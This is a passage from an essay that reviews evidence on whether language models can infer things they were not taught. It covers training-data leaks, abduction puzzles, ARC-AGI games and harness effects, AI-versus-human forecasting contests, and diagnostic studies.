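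Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of old journals. These volumes had passed the filter because library records often date a journal by its first volume. A modern editor's introduction to an old book can cause the same problem.

The low leak rates in the table may understate how many later events leaked into the training data, because a model doesn't recall everything it was trained on. TypewriterLM recalled only 20.3% of the events from before its cut-off and 0.6% of those from after it. If it recalls leaked events as well as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events had leaked. The true share could be higher, because leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and so are harder to recall, or lower, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

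A very small leak could be enough to ruin a test. One millionth of talkie's training text is 260,000 tokens, or about two long books, and a single popular account of relativity would reveal the answer.

Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's answers during this training, and one version ended up answering in lists, like a modern web page. GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern models had written. To keep later knowledge out, Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's training answers to words from an old source passage, plus a few function words such as "the".

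Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1907 doesn't work, though it would be much easier. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), on the use of language models in economics, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that telling a model to ignore what it knows leaves a 52% gap between simulated and true ignorance.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) acknowledges that, in its test of research ideas, restricting which papers a model can look up doesn't remove what the model already learned in training. The study gave each of five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what the papers contained. This can detect a model that has memorised a paper, but not one that has absorbed the paper's idea from somewhere else.

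*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) fails any answer that names a method released after the cut-off, and passes answers that describe the method without naming it. This avoids penalizing correct predictions, but it would be useless for relativity, because a model could pass by describing curved space and time without using Einstein's name for the theory.

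### Abduction in invented worlds

Researchers can avoid the problem of leaks by inventing a small world with its own facts. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, generated over 2,000 puzzles this way. Each one describes a hierarchy of made-up kinds, hides some of the facts, and asks the model for hypotheses that explain a set of observations. Here is one with a two-level hierarchy, slightly shortened:

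- **World:** Gergits, rompuses and sarpers are all kinds of dalpist. Every dalpist is brown and liquid. Gergits are also rainy. Amy is a rompus, Edward is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist.
- **Observations:** Pamela is brown, liquid and rainy.
- **Simplest correct hypothesis:** Pamela is a gergit.

This is abduction in Peirce's original sense, which infers a case from known rules and a result. A model could also explain everything by answering that Pamela is a dalpist and happens to be rainy, but that requires two assumptions instead of one.

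Sun and Saparov therefore score answers in three ways. Weak accuracy counts any answer that explains all the observations, while strong accuracy counts only the simplest one. Their quality score is the average number of observations that each hypothesis in an answer helps explain, divided by the same average for the simplest answer. The simplest answer here, "Pamela is a gergit", helps explain three observations, so its average is 3. In the longer answer, "dalpist" explains two and "rainy" explains one, for an average of 1.5 and a quality of 0.5. An answer that doesn't explain every observation gets zero.

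When there was one hidden fact and one level, every model scored above 80%. Puzzles with several hidden facts got harder very quickly. The table gives the average size of those puzzles, along with how models did without worked examples:

| Levels | Stated facts | Observations | Hidden facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | Above 80% |
| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 3.5 | Below 50%, except GPT-4o |
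| 3 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 4.6 | Lower again |
| 4 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | At least 20% weak accuracy, very low strong accuracy |

The drop between one level and two is surprising, since the number of hidden facts hardly changes. The most common mistake was to add unnecessary hypotheses. For example, a model that had worked out that every gomper is rainy would add that every dropant is rainy, which already follows because dropants are a kind of gomper. Models also got relations backwards or repeated an observation as its own explanation.

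The current version of the study adds OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4. Both did consistently better than Llama 3 70B, and their weak accuracy was nearly perfect on the shallower puzzles. They found the simplest explanation much less often, and the gap between the two measures grew with depth. So by 2026 a strong model could nearly always explain the observations in a small world, but often not in the simplest way. GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.4 and may score higher.

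How much the missing neatness matters is debatable. When three graduate-level annotators chose the best of three hypotheses for 100 puzzles, the quality score agreed with their majority choice 79% of the time. In the other cases, the majority preferred an explanation that the score ranked lower. In science, though, a habit of adding special assumptions, such as the unnecessary hypothesis of Vulcan, is a serious weakness.

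*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares abduction with deduction and induction. The deduction task was to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula, the induction task was to continue a number sequence, and the abduction task was to work backwards from a goal to the premises that would make it true. Qwen3-30B, an open model, scored 82% on deduction, 81% on induction and 74% on abduction. Llama 3.3 70B scored 33%, 55% and 16%, respectively.

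They then trained two smaller models on worked solutions and concluded that abduction is the hardest of the three to learn. For the small Llama model, training on a task raised its score by 56 points in deduction, 46 in induction and 42 in abduction. But for the small Qwen model the gains were 12, 10 and 11, so abduction improved slightly more than induction. The tasks also weren't matched for difficulty, and a harder sequence puzzle could have reversed the order. Still, a model that gets 74% on abduction has some way of doing it, whatever we call the mechanism.

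None of these puzzles requires a new concept. The word "gergit" is already in the prompt, and the model only has to infer that it applies to Pamela. Solving them refutes the broad claim that language models can't do abduction, but it doesn't test whether they could have thought of the equivalence principle.

### Gaps in stories

Everyday abduction is messier because nobody has listed the rules. A reader who finds a page missing from a story can often guess what happened on it. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, tested this by deleting one to three sentences from news articles, Wikipedia entries and short stories. They gave the resulting 9,142 items to 20 open models, which had to write the missing text. GPT-4.1-mini graded the results from 1 to 5 on fluency, faithfulness to the context, coherence, consistency and informativeness.

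The best score was 4.02, and the average with moderately detailed instructions was 3.80. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the task remains challenging for current models. But the largest model they tested has 70 billion weights, and they tested none of the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Gemma 2 2B, a tiny model by current standards, scored highest, about 0.3 points above Llama 3.3 70B.

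That ranking is a reason to be suspicious of the test. It might mean that model size doesn't help with filling gaps, as Hossain and colleagues suggest, or that the grader gives higher scores to Gemma's writing style. A smooth, plausible sentence can score well whether or not it describes what happened, and the highly rated answers almost always scored at or near the maximum on four of the five criteria. When the researchers tried a second grader, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, two of the four models they compared swapped places in the ranking.

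They also report that asking for a chain of thought raised the average by just 0.6%. However, they say they limited every model's output to twice the length of the missing text. If the limit applied to those runs too, a model restoring one sentence had only about two sentences for both its reasoning and its answer.

The check against human readers was reasonable but small. Two people graded 300 answers, and their scores had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the grader's. That is good enough to tell a bad answer from a decent one, but not to rank models whose scores differ by a few tenths of a point. The readers took eight minutes per answer, so one person would need about 1,200 hours to grade all 9,142 items for one model. Grading 300 would take 40 hours, so a few people could do that for several leading systems in a couple of weeks.

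## ARC-AGI: working out rules without instructions

In the ARC-AGI tests, the player sees a few cases and has to work out the rule, whereas Sun and Saparov told models the rules of an invented world and asked for a missing fact. Zahavy counts working out a rule from cases as an abductive leap, so the ARC-AGI scores are evidence for or against his claim about language models. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series.

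### Skill and how fast a system learns it

Chollet thinks that skill at a task says little about intelligence if the system has had unlimited practice. A program that has played millions of games of chess may beat someone who has played fifty, but the person has learned far more from each game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula takes the tasks on which a system reaches a given level of skill and averages

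generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, experience is what it is exposed to while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how much the final test differs from that experience. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed half as much knowledge and practice scores twice as high.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest program that could perform a task, and no general method finds that length. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. Chollet limited the priors to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, and limited the experience to a few examples of each rule.

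*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That is enough for the question here of whether a model can work out something nobody has told it.

### One puzzle

In the first two versions, a puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and a new grid that the solver has to change in the same way. Here is an invented puzzle in that style:

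- **Example 1:** Three blue bars stand on the bottom edge of a black grid. From left to right, they are 1, 2 and 4 cells tall. In the second grid, the 4-cell bar is red and the rest is the same.
- **Example 2:** The blue bars are 2, 1 and 1 cells tall. In the second grid, the 2-cell bar is red.
- **Test grid:** The blue bars are 3, 5 and 4 cells tall.

The rule is that the tallest bar turns red, so the solver should redraw the test grid with the 5-cell bar in red. The first example alone also fits a rule that the rightmost bar turns red, or that any bar of at least three cells does. The second example rules out both, because its red bar is on the left and only two cells tall. Endless stranger rules still fit both examples, so the solver also has to prefer a simple one.

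### From 3.0% to 92.5%

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that often require several rules in sequence. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for one in the first version. More than 400 people without special training tried the puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people solved each one. This doesn't show that any one person could solve them all.

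OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The winners of the foundation's 2025 contest reached 24% with a model that has only 4 billion weights, at a cost of about $0.20 per puzzle. In July 2026, the foundation's *GPT-5.6 Series* reported a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This gain began with models that reason at length, such as o1 and o3. Larger text predictors alone did not produce it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the next version, reports that in March 2026 the latest models still did poorly on even the first version if they had to answer without reasoning first.

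Progress continued with what ARC Prize (2025) calls refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, tests it, and uses the failure to propose a better one. In the bar puzzle, a system might guess that the rightmost bar turns red, apply this to the second example, get the wrong grid and try again. The examples provide a quick and exact check on every guess, which Gwern's daydreaming loop lacked. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributes much of the progress on both versions to software of this kind built around the models.

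A less flattering explanation is that the models have practised on similar puzzles. A developer could have a model generate and solve puzzles in the ARC-AGI style, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any private test puzzle would resemble one the model had practised. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not.

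Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's prompt presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each number stands for. Yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, both correct.

So the model had seen ARC-AGI material, but it need not have practised on millions of puzzles. The code has been public for years, and a model could pick it up from ordinary web pages. Even if the model had practised, the score would still be meaningful, because the private puzzles are all different and it would have to solve each one. By Chollet's definition, though, practice counts as experience and belongs in the bottom half of the fraction. The 92.5% is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can find this kind of rule from a few examples, but it doesn't measure how efficiently the model learned to do so.

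### Neither the rules nor the goal

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Each has several levels and takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The model's only instructions, apart from how to format its replies, are "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It has to play to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols because a picture of a key, for instance, would suggest that something needs unlocking.

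Grid puzzles come with examples chosen to reveal the rule, but in a game the player has to produce the evidence. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a special set-up where it could write and run programs. Astra began with a program for finding a way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen, and it revised its hypotheses about the game when they failed.

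Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included only games that at least two of them completed. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. The private games are harder and have different mechanics. Half of them are for testing commercial models, and half are for a competition.

### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time. Let h be the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and a the number the system took. The system's score for that level is

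(h/a)².

If the median person needed 10 actions on a level and the system needed 20, the system scores 25%. The formula would give 1% for 100 actions, but the testers stop a system once it has used five times the human number. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower the score. A system that beats the median gets a small bonus on that level, but can't score above 100% for the game.

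Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a system completes level 1 as efficiently as the median person, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%, although it has completed three of the five levels.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score around the launch, 0.50%. A system that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the median person, would have scored 6.7%. The leading models of March 2026 therefore mostly failed even the first level, which the designers intended as a tutorial, or needed several times as many moves as a person to complete it.

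### One model, two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set two records on the private games, scoring 62.7% in one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% in another. The harnesses differed in how much of its own earlier thinking the model could use.

OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of deleting them, a method known as compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced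 about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its private reasoning and compacts long records, using features that the model's developer built. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each:

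| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

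Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this comparison. It also points out that the most widely repeated figures, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

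But TNW's headline goes too far. The harness lets a model remember what it has worked out, but the model still has to work it out itself. In OpenAI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, even with retained reasoning and compaction.

The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. One from Duke University, which let the model run code to search its own history, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to one unfamiliar game but not the other. This evidence is more mixed than the foundation's conclusion that such specially engineered harnesses measure their designers' ingenuity and don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

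The 99.9% result is the better measure of whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules and goals, because the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games and because human players, like models in ordinary use, could remember their earlier thinking. The 62.7% result is better for comparing models from different companies. It also measures something harder, since a model that keeps only its notes has to select what to write down before it is clear what will matter.

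### How Astra compares with people

Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels when run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could complete the games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra has effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

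The human baseline is higher than the average tester's performance because it includes only people who completed the level. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because many testers didn't finish. The private games are harder for people as well, so Astra's 62.7% is probably also above the average tester's score.

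People are still much cheaper. The foundation paid them about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game.

### Practice again

OpenAI may have trained Astra on games like these. The foundation tries to discount systems that developers have specially prepared for the test, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. The private games differ from the public ones, so developers can't use the public games to train on close copies. They could still generate thousands of other small games with unexplained rules, and practice on those might teach a model general habits such as trying each key once.

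Many of the human testers had presumably played video games for years, so they weren't beginners either. Learning to explore is also useful, as long as it works outside the games. So the objection mainly counts against using the score to measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, which needs an estimate of past experience that nobody outside OpenAI can make.

Some evidence also suggests that models could infer rules of this kind before Astra. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes versions of five public games that replace the grids with short strings of text but keep the logic as close to the original as possible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the private games at launch, took a mean of 29 steps per level on the text versions, compared with 47 for humans. The medians were 24 for Gemini and 23 for humans.

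The result suggests that large grids caused much of Gemini's difficulty, though five games are a small sample and the public ones are easier. Large grids are hard to interpret as rows of numbers and they fill up the context, so the problem could be either vision or memory. The foundation disagrees that vision is the problem, because Opus 4.6 did so well on one game with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model write code to process the grids, which may have made up for a weakness in reading them.

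If Gemini could already work out the rules in text, the launch scores made models look worse at inference than they were, and Astra's rise comes partly from handling and remembering the grids better. To separate inference from practice, testers could ask people who have never seen ARC-AGI-3 to design games with a different interface, then run those games once on each new model.

### What the games leave out

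Another objection is that skill at abstract games is weak evidence of real judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize partly agrees. It says that it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike open-ended real-world problems.

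The biggest difference between the games and medical diagnosis is in how a player or doctor gets missing information. A player who doesn't know what a key does can use one move to press it and find out, but a doctor who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may have no further test to order, and can't undo a treatment. The games also exclude nearly all knowledge of the world, which the doctor depends on.

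The test makes that exclusion so that players have to infer the rules, since they can't recall the rules of a game nobody has described. Success therefore refutes the claim that language models can never reach a conclusion that isn't in their training text. It is weaker evidence that they could do a doctor's work, where the difficulty is often deciding which of many remembered facts apply.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to expect uneven results outside the games. It argues that models reason well where their training covers the subject and each answer can be checked exactly, while human reasoning doesn't depend on knowing the subject. That contrast seems overstated, since a cardiologist's judgement doesn't extend to car engines. But the games do meet the condition about checking, because the next frame shows at once whether a prediction was right.

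In a case slightly closer to ordinary life, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. Luck affects the game, so a good decision can turn out badly. In ARC-AGI-3, a player never has to say how sure it is, so Astra could score 99.9% without being able to tell a strong guess from a weak one.

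## Forecasts and diagnoses made before the evidence is complete

Doctors and forecasters often have to make judgments before all the information arrives, and they rely partly on intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask when that intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was usually right. They expected to disagree, but they both concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

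Some nurses in neonatal units could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't say how, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. Share prices are harder to predict, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. Feedback can also mislead. One doctor in the early 20th century was often right about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

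Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide, since a bad intuition can feel as convincing as a good one. The same two conditions apply to a language model. Neither a model nor a person can learn reliable cues from an environment that has none. A model has trained on far more cases than any nurse has seen, but its original training gives it feedback only on its prediction of the next word. If a medical note contains a wrong diagnosis, training rewards the model for predicting that diagnosis. Developers can add better feedback by training on questions whose outcomes are known. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, so the model doesn't learn from its own patients as a nurse does.

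Learning from fallible experts can still work. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, and the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it copied because it removed the clinician's inconsistency from one case to the next.

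### Questions that have no answer yet

Forecasting is a fair test of judgement because the answer, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter, doesn't exist when the question is asked. As Epoch AI points out, this means a model's training data can't contain it. Tests on past events are less reliable because a search may return an article written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a collection of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives this as the reason to doubt several early claims of superhuman forecasting.

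The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(f − o)².

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The score rewards people for saying how sure they really are. If the true probability is p, the average score for a forecast f is

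p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

No forecaster can reduce the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p. For an event with an 80% chance, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, while a more confident forecast of 0.99 scores about 0.20.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has repeatedly compared its Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on the site, with AI systems (bots) that outside developers enter in its tournaments. In the spring 2026 round, it asked 173 bots 297 questions between January and April, and asked ten Pros 99 of the same questions. It hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It formed a team of the ten best bots based on their results on the other questions, so that no bot could be selected through luck on the 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

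These comparisons use a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. If the bots gave that outcome 70% and the Pros gave it 80%, the bots score about −13. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
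|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The Pros have never lost, but their lead in the last two rounds is too small to distinguish from luck. That doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the margins tended to be larger on the questions where the bots did better.

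Individual Pros have kept more of an advantage. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. Individual rankings are noisier than the team comparison, because with so many entrants some will place too high or too low by chance.

The change was faster than expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems might overtake the Pros by the middle of 2027. But that projection was for models running on a standard prompt, and the bots in the table include systems that their developers spent months improving.

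### The price in the prompt

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its human baseline comes from superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

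Half of the questions, such as whether a share price will rise, come from databases, and machines have an advantage in looking up past values. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often involve one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these market questions too, which no AI had done before.

But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, although teams are usually more accurate. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the institute itself concedes that its estimates get less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

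Good Judgment's other objection is that entrants can copy other people's forecasts. On market questions, the prompt includes the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how far an entrant could get by repeating that price. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which in simplified form is 100(1 − √B) for a Brier score B adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. In August 2026, the figures for market questions were:

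| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The test models did barely better than a coin toss when they weren't given the price, although they also had no access to news. When they were given it, their forecasts were on average less accurate than the price itself. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no entry did demonstrably better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

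The superforecasters also saw the price, so comparing them with Cassi is still fair in that respect. But a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a system could judge well where no market exists. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

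### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Entrants could update their forecasts, and those who were closest to the truth for longest got the most points.

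This was an open contest, so the people who entered were not necessarily the world's best. It also lasted only four months. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers, and conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. A good record over four months doesn't tell us whether AI systems can do better over ten years, and people may have to wait ten years to find out.

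Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot in Texas, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had together raised over $15 million.

### How much comes from the model

A forecasting bot is usually a general model in a harness, which forecasters call a scaffold. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a bot from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the bot had read 16 websites and started three copies of the model to research parts of the question. After five minutes, it gave a 7% probability, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and 50 years of vaccine research had failed.

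Nobody has divided the accuracy of such systems neatly among their parts, but several comparisons give a rough idea:

- **Model:** Until the middle of 2025, the choice of model mattered most. Metaculus runs simple bots that all use the same prompt, and its version with OpenAI's o1 won the bot tournament in early 2025. By spring 2026, none of these simple bots reached the top ten.
- **Scaffold:** In autumn 2025, the five best bots beat simple bots by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold was worth about nine months of progress.
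- **Search:** In one live test that *AI forecasting in 2026* describes, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. No single search service was consistently better than the others.
- **Averaging:** The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros in spring 2026, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots did harm. In the summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08.
- **Recalibration:** Adjusting the final probabilities to correct for past over- or underconfidence improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

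These figures come from different seasons and measures, so they can't be combined. They suggest that a model without current information is nearly useless for this work, and a strong model with search can do most of what the best systems do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models about six months behind the specialised systems.

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville argues that AI systems are winning more through research than through judgement. The system he works with, from the startup Preseen, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He still thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, because models lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living. But he thinks judgement matters less than he once did, because people often use it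 in place of analysis they don't have time to do. He also says the systems sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make.

This is a problem for Denning's argument. Machines may lack an experienced forecaster's tacit knowledge, as he argues, but they can apparently make up for much of it by reading more.

AI systems are, or were until recently, weak at conditional questions, such as how a party's election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Most real decisions depend on conditional forecasts, since someone choosing between two policies needs to know what would happen under each.

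### Deciding what to ask

A forecaster is given the question, but a doctor starts with a patient's complaint and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Ordinary medical exam questions don't test these decisions because they supply all the relevant findings at once.

Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested doctors and AI systems on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, showing them only a short opening description of each. They could ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model had the full case and released a finding only when asked for it. Each visit and test had a price.

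In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, one model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for mistakes. With OpenAI's o3, the system diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, at about $2,400 each. Practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20%, at about $2,960 each. Without the panel, o3 still diagnosed nearly 79% correctly, but at about $7,850 each, so at this setting the panel mainly saved money.

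The comparison is unfair to the doctors, who were generalists and weren't allowed to use search engines, reference works or AI, or to consult colleagues. In practice, a family doctor with a patient this puzzling would look things up and refer the patient to a specialist. Their 20% score therefore doesn't measure how often the medical system would have found the answer.

The cases are also unusual, because journals publish the ones that are hard and instructive. Suppose a finding occurs in 90% of patients with a rare disease and 5% of those without it. If half the patients in a collection have the disease, a patient with the finding has about a 95% chance of having it. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, as in an ordinary clinic, that chance is less than 2%. A system could do very well on journal cases and still send many healthy people for biopsies, which this test couldn't detect because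 it included no healthy patients.

### Patients in emergency rooms and clinics

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, first posted in 2024 and later extended, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on real emergency cases. They randomly selected patients at a Boston hospital and gave o1 and the doctors the same text from each patient's records, as it stood at three points: arrival, the first examination by a doctor, and admission. o1 proposed better diagnoses than the doctors, and its lead was largest on arrival, when the records contained the least information.

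That is direct evidence of good judgement based on incomplete information. However, the model worked from what nurses and doctors had chosen to write down, so it didn't have to notice that a patient looked grey or decide what to ask. It also had no influence on the patients' care.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) followed 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that used an OpenAI model to check their notes and warn them of possible errors. In a sample of visits reviewed by independent doctors, these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. The study found no significant difference in how many patients later said they felt better. OpenAI took part in the research. People still examined the patients and made the decisions, so the result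 supports using AI to check clinicians' work rather than to replace them.

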